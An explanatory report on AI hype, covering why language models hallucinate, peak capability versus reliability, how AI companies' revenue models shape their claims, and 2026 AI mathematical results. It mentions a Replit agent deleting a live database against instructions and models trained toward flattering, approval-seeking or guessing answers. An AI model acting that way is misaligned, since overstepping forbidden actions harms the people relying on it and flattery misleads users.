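# AI hype and the commercial incentives behind calling language models oracles or snake oil

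## What hype, oracle and snake oil mean here

A language model is a computer program that developers train on large amounts of text to predict what comes next, and then train further to answer questions and carry out tasks. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. Their makers sell access to individuals, companies and governments, and people have argued over whether the products live up to the marketing since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. The title of Carl Bergstrom and Jevin West's free online course, *Modern-Day Oracles or Bullshit Machines* (2025), names the two extreme answers. An oracle here means a source whose answers people can trust without checking.

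Bergstrom and West lean heavily towards "bullshit", but they agree with the enthusiasts on a good deal. They quote Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who thinks AI will be the "most transformative technology humanity has ever created", and they agree that it will affect nearly every part of daily life. They also consider it a dramatic advance that ordinary people can now talk to a computer in ordinary language. But they object that the same programs will produce falsehood and filler on an unprecedented scale. Both sides therefore mostly agree that the programs are useful, and the harder question is how far to trust them.

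### How a program that predicts text comes to be wrong

Training has two main stages. In the first, the program computes a probability for each possible next word in a text, and the developers' software adjusts the program's internal numbers to make the actual next word more probable. Bergstrom and West, in *Autocomplete in Overdrive*, give the example of a horse and a cow who have eaten their fill of grass and go home to the... Most people finish with "barn", and so does ChatGPT. After training on terabytes of text, the program can continue a story, a business letter or a piece of computer code. In the second stage, people rate its answers, and the developers train it towards the answers that people prefer. This makes it good at conversation but also prone to flattery, because people like agreement and praise.

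The way such a program is made doesn't establish that it is incapable of logical reasoning, though Bergstrom and West conclude that it is. A training goal does not determine what a program must learn to meet it, and a program that can somehow work out which line follows from which will be much better at predicting the next line of a proof.

Researchers have a better understanding of why fluent text can be false. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), three of whose authors work at OpenAI, traces confident falsehoods, or "hallucinations", to ordinary statistical error. A program can learn spelling from examples because spelling follows patterns, but a stranger's birthday follows none. When nothing in the data separates the true date from 364 false ones, a program that must produce a date will usually produce a wrong one in a fluent sentence.

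Later training could teach a model to admit ignorance, but the usual tests discourage it. A typical benchmark (a set of test questions used to compare models) gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model is 10 percent sure of an answer, its expected score is a tenth of a point for guessing and zero for saying "I don't know". If each wrong answer lost a third of a point, guessing would raise the expected score only when the model was more than 25 percent sure. Kalai and colleagues want the influential existing benchmarks to stop penalizing uncertainty in their scoring, and they do not think that extra tests for hallucination would be enough.

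*The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) gives two other explanations. Xu and colleagues proved in 2024 that no language model can be free of error on every possible input. That rules out a literal oracle, but it doesn't establish an error rate for the questions people ask. And since human raters prefer answers that agree with them, the second stage of training can reward false answers that please them. However, larger models estimate their own chance of being right reasonably well on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions, so they already have some of what they need to say "I don't know" honestly.

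### The best a model can do, and how often it does it

Much of the quarrel arises because some people quote a model's peak capability, which is the best it can do, and others quote its reliability, which is how often it is right when somebody depends on it. If a model solves a certain problem four times in five and the tries are independent, it has a better than 99.9 percent chance of succeeding at least once in five tries, but only a 33 percent chance of succeeding in all five. An enthusiast and a sceptic can therefore film opposite results from the same model without faking anything.

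In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The models worked as agents, operating tools such as web browsers and databases by themselves. One benchmark, GAIA, has 165 general-assistant tasks. The other, τ-bench, simulates airline customer service. The researchers kept only 26 of its 50 tasks because earlier checkers had found errors in the rest. With the faulty tasks included, the agents looked less accurate and more overconfident than they were. Each agent attempted each task five times.

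They scored reliability separately from accuracy, borrowing from aviation and nuclear engineering. Their consistency measure is the average of (2*p* − 1)² over all tasks, where *p* is the agent's success rate on a task. An agent that always solves the same half of the tasks and always fails the other half scores 1. An agent that solves every task half of the time scores 0. Both are 50 percent accurate, but a customer can learn which tasks to give the first agent.

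Over 24 months accuracy climbed, while overall reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely at all on GAIA. Agents' stated confidence matched their success rates noticeably better, and the newest models broke the customer-service rules much less often. But consistency stayed low, and small models were often as consistent as large ones or more so. Many models did worse when the researchers reworded the instructions. They describe an "industry-wide plateau", but two benchmarks with one software set-up each are thin evidence for that, as the researchers partly concede. Kapoor and his co-author Arvind Narayanan have an interest in the subject because they also wrote the book *AI Snake Oil*, and OpenAI and Google gave the team computing credits.

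Researchers can only partly explain why the same model can be brilliant at one job and erratic at the next. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that models find it easier to behave consistently on structured tasks, while open-ended tasks offer more ways to fail. They also suggest that larger models vary more from run to run because they have more ways to reach a solution. Kalai and colleagues' reasoning implies that a model will also do worse where the facts follow no pattern.

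How much this matters depends on whether someone checks the agent's work. An agent that succeeds on 90 percent of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a good assistant to a programmer who reviews its output, but it is dangerous with unsupervised access to a company's records. An AI assistant from the software firm Replit, for example, deleted a live database despite instructions forbidding it.

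### Why talk sounds like thought

People trusted chatbots too much long before chatbots were any good. In the mid-1960s Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, wrote ELIZA, whose best-known script imitated a psychotherapist. According to Smithsonian magazine's *Why the Computer Scientist Behind the World's First Chatbot Dedicated His Life*, ELIZA looked for a keyword and rephrased the user's sentence, so that "I am X" became "How long have you been X". When it found no keyword, it used a phrase like "please go on".

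*Weizenbaum's Secretary* (2024), from the Eliza Archaeology project, reproduces a 1976 passage in which Weizenbaum wrote that he was startled by how deeply people became involved with ELIZA. His secretary had watched him work on it for months and knew she was typing to a program, but after a few exchanges she asked him to leave the room. He concluded that brief exposure could induce "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people". This is one anecdote, from a man who spent much of his life warning against such projection, and "delusional" may be too strong a word for someone who wanted privacy.

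The tendency to project thought and feeling onto a program because it uses words is now called the "ELIZA effect". In *Turing Tests and Bullshit Benchmarks*, Bergstrom and West argue that companies exploit it deliberately, and elsewhere in the same course they call the chat window a marketing masterstroke. They also cite a study in the *Journal of Marketing* which found that people who know less about AI are more inclined to use it because it seems magical to them. If that holds, sellers have little reason to explain how the programs work.

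### Hype

The philosopher Adriana Placani treats the ELIZA effect as part of hype. In *Anthropomorphism in AI* (2024), she defines hype as the "misrepresentation and over-inflation of AI capabilities and performance", and argues that describing machines in human terms contributes to it. In one study she cites, health professionals compared answers to 195 patient questions and rated 45 percent of ChatGPT's answers as empathetic, against under 5 percent of the physicians'. Placani objects that a program cannot empathise. Her objection applies to anyone who infers from the result that ChatGPT cares, but less to the professionals, who were judging the wording of replies.

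In *Understanding the Problem of "Hype"*, Kristen Intemann (2022) describes hype more broadly, for science in general, as exaggerating the benefits of something, or the evidence for them, in a way that hides risks or invites inferences the evidence does not support. Hype does not require a false statement. Her example is a run of news stories about elite athletes who had injections of platelet-rich plasma. Most of the stories never claimed scientific proof, but they left out that trials had found little sign of benefit for most such injuries. A company likewise hypes a model when it announces the model's best exam result and omits how often the model fails.

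Intemann also argues that calling something hype involves a value judgment, because how much evidence a claim needs depends on who is listening and how much an error would harm them. Experts can discount the enthusiasm in a grant proposal, but patients mostly can't do the same with a headline. So two people may agree on every figure about a language model and still disagree about whether an advertisement for it is hype.

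She uses "hype" only for optimism and calls exaggerated danger "alarmism". Other writers call both hype, and this wider usage suits AI better because warnings can also bring in attention and money. The historian Lee Vinsel uses "criti-hype" for criticism that accepts a company's claims about its technology's power and turns them into warnings. *Misrepresented Technological Solutions in Imagined Futures* (2024) defines hype as any claim about AI that lacks empirical or rigorous theoretical support. Drawing on these definitions, this report uses "hype" for public claims about a technology that go beyond the evidence for them and attract money, attention or urgency. A claim can be hype when someone makes it and later turn out to be true.

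Sociologists have studied the effects that such claims have in the meantime. In *A Sociology of Expectations*, Brown and Michael (2003) proposed that scholars study how people use talk of the future to "marshal resources, coordinate activities and manage uncertainty", instead of trying to predict the future themselves. A promise brings in investors, their money draws researchers, and the presence of both makes the promise look sounder to the next investor. Promises thus influence what gets built, but not whether it works. Brown and Michael, who studied the transplanting of animal organs into people, call the past "littered with failed futures". The Expectations Network, a group of scholars formed in 2002, likewise observes that early hype is often vastly out of proportion to the results.

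AI also has a history of failed predictions. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but no computer beat the reigning champion in a match until 1997. In 1966 an official American committee found machine translation slower, less accurate and more expensive than human translators, and most of the funding ended. Britain cut its support for AI after a damning report by the mathematician James Lighthill in 1973, and in the late 1980s a commercial boom in "expert systems", programs that applied rules taken from human specialists, collapsed. Researchers call these slumps "AI winters", and *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* (2026) attributes them to the hype that preceded them. Computers did eventually master chess and translation, so the promises were wrong mainly about dates, but that didn't help the people who funded the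 early work.

### Snake oil and bullshit

"Snake oil" is a harsher charge. In the usual story, Clark Stanley, the self-styled "Rattle Snake King", killed snakes before a crowd at the 1893 Chicago world's fair and sold their oil as a cure for rheumatism, toothache and partial paralysis. Emiko Hastings points out in *The Original Snake Oil Salesman* that Stanley is the only source for the show, that no official list of exhibitors mentions him, and that a Chicago medical journal was already describing rattlesnake oil as a quack's cure in 1882. Federal chemists tested his liniment and found light mineral oil with about 1 percent fatty oil, some red pepper and perhaps traces of camphor and turpentine. In 1916 the government charged Stanley under the Food and Drugs Act, and he paid a $20 fine.

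Snake oil liniment may well have warmed the skin, but it did not do what its label claimed. Applied to AI, the term means a product sold on claims that it does not and probably cannot meet. A product that sometimes does part of what the seller promises is a different case.

Stanley lasted as long as he did partly because the law was hard to apply. Smithsonian magazine's *How Snake Oil Became a Symbol of Fraud and Deception* says that in 1912 Congress banned false claims of a cure on medicine labels, but only if the seller intended to deceive. A seller could defend himself by saying he believed in his product.

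A test of that sort works badly on a kind of speaker the philosopher Harry Frankfurt described in *On Bullshit* (1988). Frankfurt separates bullshit from lying by the speaker's attitude to the truth. As Cardiff University's *Bullshit You Can Believe In* (2018) summarises him, the liar takes care not to speak the truth, while the bullshitter does not care whether what he says is true or false. A bullshitter wants an effect on his audience and doesn't have to keep track of the facts as a liar does, so some of what he says may happen to be true.

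In *The Nature of Bullshit*, Bergstrom and West apply the word "bullshit" to language models. They prefer it to "hallucination", which suggests a malfunction, because a model that invents a fact is doing what its designers built it to do, which is to guess and sound confident. This is a fair description of the first stage of training, but it fits less well with the evidence that models carry usable signals of their own uncertainty. Frankfurt's idea of bullshit also concerns an attitude, which a program may not have. The word applies more easily to the people selling the models. A salesman who advertises a model as dependable is lying if he knows it fails a third of the time, but if he never asked for the failure rate, he can say, like the liniment seller, that he believed in his product.

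## How AI companies are paid and what that rewards them for saying

How an AI company earns its money affects whether its salespeople have any reason to ask how often its product fails. These companies get money from subscribers, businesses that pay for what they use, advertisers and investors, who find out at very different speeds whether a claim was true. A programmer who pays for a coding agent often knows within an hour whether the code runs, while someone who buys shares in the belief that AI will transform the economy may wait ten years to find out whether it has.

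### What OpenAI and Anthropic earn

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, took in $13 billion in 2025 and spent $34 billion, according to Financial Times figures in Stan's *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO* (2026). The revenue beat OpenAI's target of $10 billion. About $19 billion of the spending went to research and development, and close to $6 billion, nearly half as much as the company's revenue, went to sales and marketing. Investors make up the difference. In the first half of 2026, SoftBank, Nvidia and more than two dozen others invested $122 billion at a valuation of $852 billion, about 65 times OpenAI's 2025 revenue.

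OpenAI's main rival is Anthropic, which makes Claude. *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026) collects press reports of what OpenAI told investors in November 2026. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) summarises the results Anthropic published in an amended prospectus, the document a company must file before it sells shares to the public.

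| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, April to June 2026 | $6.7 billion | $11.6 billion |
| Revenue, July to September 2026 | $10 billion | $17 billion |
| Growth from one quarter to the next | almost 50% | about 47% |
| Adjusted operating margin, July to September | −109% | 15% |

"Adjusted" means the company has left some costs out. Anthropic's adjusted figure excludes the cost of giving shares to staff and matching their donations to charity. With those costs included, Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million.

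AI companies can also choose how they count revenue. Anthropic counts sales that its cloud partners make, while OpenAI counts only its share of some partner sales, so the gap between their reported revenues would be smaller if they used the same method. OpenAI also told investors that it ended September with about $50 billion in "annualised" revenue, which is the current rate of sales projected over a full year. Four times its third-quarter revenue is $40 billion. Neither number is false, but a fast-growing company looks bigger when it quotes its latest rate.

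Critics can also pick numbers selectively, such as Anthropic's net loss of $80.7 billion on revenue of $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026. Rijo (2026) notes in *Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO with $16.3bn in first-half revenue* that $72.4 billion of that loss was a non-cash charge. Anthropic had borrowed with notes that convert into shares, and as the company became more valuable, accounting rules required it to record the notes as a larger debt. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz puts the company's cash flow for the same six months at positive $3.9 billion.

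### Subscriptions

Anyone can use ChatGPT without paying. OpenAI launched a "Plus" subscription at $20 a month in 2023 and a "Pro" subscription at $200 a month in late 2024. The more expensive plans have higher limits and stronger models. To sell them, the company has to persuade people that the next plan up is noticeably better than the one they have.

A flat monthly fee brings in the same amount however much a subscriber uses the product, but the company has to pay for the computing behind every answer. It therefore profits most from subscribers who believe strongly in the product but use it moderately. This gives companies a reason to advertise peak capability, such as the hardest exam a model has passed, because people will pay for an ability they might need one day.

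Subscribers who feel misled can cancel, which can make overselling unprofitable, as an example with invented numbers shows. If each subscriber yields $18 a month after costs and 5 percent of subscribers leave every month, the average subscriber stays for 1/0.05 = 20 months and is worth $360, so 100 sign-ups are worth $36,000. Now the company advertises the same product as an adviser that is never wrong. It gets 150 sign-ups, but the new subscribers are disappointed and 10 percent of them leave every month. They stay for ten months on average and are worth $180 each, so the company earns $27,000, a quarter less than before, despite getting 50 percent more sign-ups.

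In general, if *N* people sign up, each yields *m* dollars a month, and a share *c* of those remaining leaves every month, the sign-ups are worth *N* × *m* / *c* dollars. Exaggeration therefore pays only if it raises sign-ups by a larger proportion than it raises the monthly departure rate. In the example, the company would break even on the exaggeration if that rate rose to 7.5 percent.

This restraint is weak where subscribers can't see the errors. Someone who asks for a summary of their own employment contract may notice a mistake, but someone who asks about medieval taxation probably won't notice a plausible but invented answer, so it won't stop them from renewing. Subscribers may also renew because a model flatters them. Subscription income rewards a company for pleasing its users, and rewards accuracy only to the extent that users can spot errors.

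This restraint also takes time to work. If the honest company signs up 100 people every month and the exaggerating one signs up 150, the exaggerating company has more subscribers for the first 21 months. The honest company catches up in the 22nd month and eventually has 2,000 subscribers to its rival's 1,500. A manager who expects to raise money, launch a new model or change jobs within a year and a half may never see the exaggeration hurt subscriber numbers.

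### Advertising

OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in the United States in early 2026, for people on the free plan and the cheapest paid one, and promised that advertisers would not influence the answers. Advertisers pay to reach people, so this income grows with the number of users and how often they come back. OpenAI can therefore earn money from people who only half trust ChatGPT's advice and would never pay $20 a month for it.

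Selling advertisements in ChatGPT rewards OpenAI for presenting it as the place to bring every question, including questions about what to buy. It also rewards OpenAI for promising that advertisers don't influence the answers, since an advertisement is worth more beside an answer the reader trusts. OpenAI would have this reason to make the promise whether or not it meant to keep it, so the promise alone is weak evidence. But OpenAI also has a reason to keep it, because getting caught breaking it would damage both subscriptions and advertising.

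### Usage pricing and contracts with businesses

Anthropic depends much less on individuals. It filed its prospectus on 26 October 2026. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, reports that about $13.1 billion of the company's $16.28 billion first-half revenue, roughly 80 percent, came from businesses that pay by usage. Usage is measured in tokens, which are words or pieces of words that the model reads or writes.

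*Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* (Rijo, 2026) describes Anthropic's products. Companies use the Claude Platform to build their own tools, such as a shop's customer-service bot. Claude Code plans, writes and tests software. Claude Cowork, which Anthropic is merging with its ordinary chat application, opens files and operates other programs for office workers. Most of the money comes from heavy users. Anthropic has 11,900 customers who spend more than $100,000, while business users who don't write code spend an average of less than $75 a month.

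An agent working through a long job uses far more tokens than a chatbot answering a question, so usage pricing rewards a company for saying its model can do whole jobs. Anthropic calls its agents "Virtual Collaborators", a name that invites businesses to compare the price with a colleague's salary. Businesses usually budget much more for salaries than for software. The average office user still spends under $75 a month, which is typical of software.

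Customers pay for failures as well. If each attempt costs $2 and the customer retries until one works, an agent that succeeds on a share *p* of its attempts costs an average of $2/*p* per finished job. That is $2.50 for an agent that succeeds 80% of the time and $4 for one that succeeds half the time, not counting the cost of checking which attempts worked. A seller can earn more from an unreliable agent until the customer works out the cost per finished job.

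Many customers calculate their cost per task, so usage pricing also leads companies to make claims that customers can check. Anthropic states in its prospectus that Claude Opus 5.5 cut customers' costs per task by about 40 percent compared with Claude Opus 5. The figure is an average, so a customer with unusual tasks may save less, but that customer can find out from a month's invoices. Invoices can't be used to check the prospectus's opening sentence, "For the first time in history, intelligence is something humans can build."

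Customers who find that a claim was wrong can act quickly. Anthropic warns in the prospectus that many of its contracts let customers cut their usage or leave with little or no notice. But Anthropic cannot cut its own costs as fast. Kahn reports that it had promised to buy at least $475 billion of cloud computing, much of which it must pay for however little its customers use, and that leases on chips took the total to as much as $750 billion. A week later the amended prospectus put all commitments at $895.4 billion, about 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. To meet these commitments, the company told investors, "We must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly," though it also expects its growth rate to fall.

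Anthropic's customers can punish an exaggeration within weeks, but the company can pay its bills only if sales keep growing. The high margin on each sale adds to the pressure to sell more. In the first half of the year, the computing that served customers cost $2.4 billion, or about 15 cents for each dollar of revenue, while computing for research and new models cost $9.7 billion. Once the company has trained a model, most of what an extra customer pays can go toward the next one. Competition is also pushing prices down. Anthropic estimates that price reductions and contract discounts took about $600 million off its revenue between the second and third quarters.

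Kahn describes one way out, in which Anthropic offers cheaper tokens to businesses that sign contracts for several years, with a minimum spend and no right to cancel. This changes which claims are profitable. A business that signs for three years decides based on demonstrations and a trial, and if it is disappointed in the fourth month, the seller loses nothing until the contract ends. The seller therefore gains by making promises about models it has not built yet and about its own staying power and trustworthiness. For example, Anthropic tells businesses that Claude follows written rules about safety and honesty, which is harder for a buyer to check than a price. Such contracts are still a small part of the business. In June 2026 customers had committed to about $10.8 billion of future spending, less than one quarter's revenue, so the great majority of Anthropic's expected sales depend on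 customers who can leave.

### Investors

Anthropic raised $81.3 billion at $83 a share in the largest initial public offering on record, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Trading began on 19 November 2026 at $111.50, and the price had fallen to about $95 by mid-afternoon. One person CBS News quotes attributed the swings to "wildly different opinions" about how profitable the company would be.

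The offer price valued Anthropic at $1.5 trillion, despite investors' fears of an AI bubble (AP, *Anthropic begins trading as a $1.5 trillion company in the biggest IPO*, 2026). That is about 22 times its annual revenue at the third-quarter rate. A 1 percent rise in the share price therefore adds about $15 billion to the company's value, nearly as much as its customers paid it in that quarter. Many people had a stake in that price on the first day. Staff could sell a tenth of their shares immediately (Dina, *'An important barometer for investors' AI appetite'*, 2026), and the company set aside up to 20 percent of the offered shares for members of the public (Revell, *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO*, 2026).

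Investors who pay for growth can reverse the result of the subscription example. After six months, the company that exaggerates has 703 subscribers and the honest one has 530. Suppose both now sell a tenth of their shares, and investors value each company at 20 times what its subscribers yield in a year. The honest company raises about $229,000 and the exaggerating company about $304,000. The extra $75,000 is more than the exaggerating company loses on its six months of sign-ups, which will eventually bring in $54,000 less than the honest company's. The people who bought its shares bear that loss.

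Exaggerating to attract subscribers impresses investors only if they look at growth and ignore cancellations. An investor who asks how many subscribers leave each month will see that each of the exaggerating company's subscribers is worth half as much. Anthropic's prospectus reports that customers can leave at short notice and that growth slowed from 144 percent in the second quarter to 47 percent in the third. It includes a good deal of this kind of information, partly because a company is liable for false statements to investors. The prospectus therefore contains both the line about building intelligence and a warning that Claude can make things up.

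Investors mostly buy a claim about the future, and Anthropic's is ambitious. Mowshowitz reads the core of its plan as "closing the loop", or having its AI do more and more of the work of building better AI, and he reports that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it fails. He also thinks Anthropic plays down the danger of catastrophe to sound like a normal company. If he is right, investors do not reward every kind of dramatic claim.

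Anthropic's legal form may weaken its incentive to raise its share price. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the company as a public benefit corporation, which must balance its shareholders' financial interests against those of other people it affects and a stated public purpose, the responsible development of AI. Its seven founders share control of 50.1 percent of the ordinary votes, so outside shareholders can't force them to chase growth. But Anthropic must still pay for hundreds of billions of dollars of computing, and its staff get richer when the shares go up.

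### The contract that depended on AGI

For several years, a claim that OpenAI had built artificial general intelligence (AGI) could have changed the terms of a contract worth billions. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". When Microsoft invested in OpenAI in 2019, OpenAI agreed to license some of its "pre-AGI technologies". *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces the arrangement from then on. Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology would have lapsed if OpenAI had reached AGI.

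The clause gave OpenAI and Microsoft opposite interests in whether OpenAI had reached AGI. Until October 2025 OpenAI alone could decide this, and according to Fortune (2025), Microsoft reportedly worried that OpenAI would declare it too early. Microsoft had put more than $13 billion into the company by then. OpenAI could use the threat of a declaration as leverage, while Microsoft had good reason to insist that the technology still fell short.

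The charter's definition is too vague for a contract, since people could argue for years about what counts as "most economically valuable work". In December 2024 The Information, a technology news site, reported that under a 2023 agreement OpenAI would reach AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits its earliest investors were entitled to, about $100 billion in total. That looked a long way off, because OpenAI was losing money and, according to The Decoder, expected no annual profit before 2029.

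The financial test has little to do with intelligence. A company with a modest model and a strong advertising business could come close to passing it, while a system that proved deep theorems at a loss would fail. The test was also whether systems were able to generate the money, which leaves room for relying on a forecast. OpenAI meanwhile kept the charter's definition of "AGI" on its website, so the term meant one thing to the public and, if the report is right, something different to the investors who had seen the documents.

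In October 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft revised the terms. OpenAI (2025) announced that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI. Until then, Microsoft would keep its exclusive rights and OpenAI would keep paying it a share of revenue. Microsoft also secured rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032, including any built after AGI, so it had much less to lose from a declaration. It now held about 27 percent of OpenAI, worth some $135 billion, and so gained from anything that made OpenAI look more valuable.

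Under the current terms, dated 27 April 2026, OpenAI pays Microsoft a share of its revenue until 2030, up to a fixed total and "independent of OpenAI's technology progress" (OpenAI, 2026). Microsoft keeps its licence until 2032, but the licence is no longer exclusive. Willison and the technology site The Verge both take the quoted phrase to mean that the AGI clause no longer applies. Under the published terms, announcing AGI would no longer change what OpenAI owes Microsoft, though OpenAI might still want the publicity and its investors might still pay more for its shares.

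Microsoft is both a shareholder in OpenAI and a supplier to it, so it has a financial interest in praising OpenAI's models. Bishop (2026), in *Bigger than Bing or Xbox*, found in Microsoft's accounts that OpenAI brought it $10 billion in the quarter to 30 September 2026, about 11 percent of Microsoft's revenue. That equals OpenAI's own revenue for the same three months, so investors' money must be paying for much of what OpenAI buys.

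### How much an interested claim is worth

These incentives don't make the companies' claims false. Sellers want to praise their products whether they are good or bad, and listeners can judge how much weight to give the praise.

Suppose a buyer thinks there is a 30 percent chance that a model can do a certain job without supervision, and the seller then announces that it can. The seller had a 90 percent chance of announcing this if it were true and a 60 percent chance if it were false. Out of 1,000 such models, sellers would make the announcement for 270 of the 300 that can do the job and 420 of the 700 that can't. So 270 of the 690 announcements would be true, and the buyer's estimate should rise from 30 to 39 percent.

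Now suppose the buyer hears instead from an independent tester, who passes 90 percent of the models that can do the job and 10 percent of those that can't. The tester passes 270 good models and 70 bad ones, so 79 percent of the models that pass are good. A pass should therefore raise the buyer's belief that a model can do the job from 30 to 79 percent.

How far an announcement should shift a buyer's belief depends on how many times more likely it is to be made when it is true than when it is false. This ratio is 1.5 for the seller and 9 for the tester. If a seller would make the announcement whatever the facts, the ratio is 1 and the buyer learns nothing from it. An announcement would count against a model only if the seller were more likely to make it when it was false, which would be very odd behaviour. "They would say that, wouldn't they?" is therefore a good reason to leave one's belief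 unchanged, but not to lower it.

A buyer can learn more from a seller's silence than from its praise. With the same numbers, sellers say nothing about 30 of the good models and 280 of the bad ones, so when a seller who usually boasts says nothing about a model, the buyer's estimate of the chance that it is good should fall from 30 percent to about 10 percent. If a company publishes its new model's scores on only nine of ten well-known benchmarks, buyers have reason to suspect that the model did poorly on the tenth.

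How a company earns its money affects the 0.6 probability that it would make the claim even if it were false. A seller has less to gain from a false claim when customers will check it against their invoices and can leave next month. If the probability falls to 0.3, the same announcement raises the buyer's belief to 56 percent. Anthropic's statement about cost per task therefore deserves more weight than its statements about where AI is heading, although the company wants people to believe both.

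Repeated announcements are weaker evidence than they seem. If Microsoft repeats OpenAI's announcement without checking it, the buyer's confidence should stay at 39 percent. Even if Microsoft had judged the model itself, with the same bias as OpenAI, the two announcements together would raise the buyer's confidence only to 49 percent, well below where one independent test would put it.

Admissions that hurt a company can be strong evidence, because few companies would invent them. Anthropic, for example, had no reason to make up $600 million of lost revenue. General warnings are weaker evidence because lawyers put them into every prospectus, however serious the risk is. Mowshowitz calls most of the text in such filings repetitious boilerplate. Testers have interests too. A tester who needs a company's goodwill to get early access to its models might pass 30 percent of the bad ones. A pass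 from that tester would raise a buyer's confidence that a model is good to 56 percent, the same level as an announcement from a seller whose customers check its claims.

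## The case for the large claims

The promoters' case rests partly on what AI companies' models did in 2026 and partly on an argument the promoters were already making before then. Outsiders can check much of the 2026 record, so even a buyer who discounts everything the companies say about themselves has to account for it.

### The argument

Sam Altman made this case most compactly in *Three Observations*, a short essay from February 2025. He wrote that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it, so each equal step up takes several times the resources of the one before. He added that a given level of AI gets about ten times cheaper every year. If each step takes ten times the resources, a company with a constant budget can climb about one step a year. He also called the social value of steadily rising intelligence "super-exponential in nature",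 which would justify spending ever more on it. Four months later, in *The Gentle Singularity*, he wrote that "the takeoff has started" and that 2026 would probably bring systems able to work out new insights.

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, imagined AI as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". He thought it could arrive as early as 2026 or take much longer, and he guessed that it would compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five to ten years. He did not think intelligence alone would be enough, because experiments on living things take time, some of the necessary data don't exist yet, and laws and habits change slowly.

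Demis Hassabis co-founded Google DeepMind and shared a Nobel Prize for AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins. He told the Guardian in 2025 that AI would be "10 times bigger than the Industrial Revolution", and perhaps ten times faster.

By 2026 some of these claims described present benefits. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, writes in the foreword to the company's *2026 Public Benefit Report* that AI's benefits are "already starting to arrive". With Claude's help, the World Health Organization's Africa office produces its situation report on an Ebola outbreak in under an hour, a task that used to take up to a day. Security teams used Claude to find more than 33,000 serious flaws in widely used software. These results are useful but modest compared with an Industrial Revolution.

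The promoters conclude that strong early claims are forecasts. A forecaster who gets a date wrong isn't lying unless they knew better at the time. But this defence covers only statements about the future. Someone who buys a model today gets today's model, so the claim that it is an expert needs different evidence from the claim that it will become one.

### What the models did in 2026

Test scores rose steadily for years before that. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, lists results on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level science on which guessing earns about 25 percent. Claude 2 (July 2023) scored 35 percent, a version of GPT-4o (August 2024) scored 49 percent, and Grok 4 (July 2025) scored 87 percent.

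Unlike an exam question, an open problem in mathematics has no known answer. In early 2026 the mathematician Daniel Litt told Epoch AI that a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for high school students, was a good baseline for what to expect from the best models. By the end of November, AI systems had proved, or helped people prove, results on four of the best-known open questions in mathematics and computer science.

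| Problem | What the proof establishes | Who released it, in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Navier–Stokes | The equations of fluid flow can "blow up", giving infinite speeds | OpenAI in September, for a fluid with an outside force acting on it; Levent Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster in November, without the force |
| Unique Games Conjecture | For many optimisation problems, even slightly beating the standard approximations is so hard that probably no fast method exists | OpenAI in October |
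| Riemann hypothesis | The count of prime numbers never strays far from a known estimate | Alpöge, working with Claude, in November |
| VP ≠ VNP | The arithmetic needed to compute the "permanent" of a grid of numbers grows faster than any polynomial in the grid's size | Anthropic and then OpenAI in November |

djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and counted 32 of the top 100 as resolved in six months. That is more than in all the years from 1992 to 2025, when the best single year had four. Counts like this can flatter, because "open" sometimes means only that nobody has noticed the old proof. On a website that collects the problems of the mathematician Paul Erdős, 111 changed from "open" to "solved" between January 2024 and August 2025, and Quanta Magazine (2026) notes that some of those had been solved years earlier. It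 is hard to believe that anyone had overlooked a proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

No one has to take that proof on trust, because Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, wrote it with Claude in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. The proof is 17 million lines long, and Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, reports that independent mathematicians announced the next day that several checking programs had accepted it. People still did part of the work. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge steered the search from a simpler setting towards one where two ideas might work together, and he credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late on. Mathematicians now know that the hypothesis is true but have little idea why. According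 to Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics*, Alpöge's attempt to turn the proof into ordinary prose passed 250,000 pages, and he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop".

The models' failure rate is harder to find out. Around the start of August, OpenAI announced ten mathematical results. Willison (2026), in *1st August 2026*, understood that each had cost under $2,000, and remarked that OpenAI hadn't said how many problems it had spent the money on without success. A writer at the newsletter Understanding AI guessed that the model had solved 1 to 5 percent of the problems it tried. An OpenAI researcher had mentioned that the failures included the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous questions that each carry a million-dollar prize. In September, OpenAI published its proof for one of them, Navier–Stokes.

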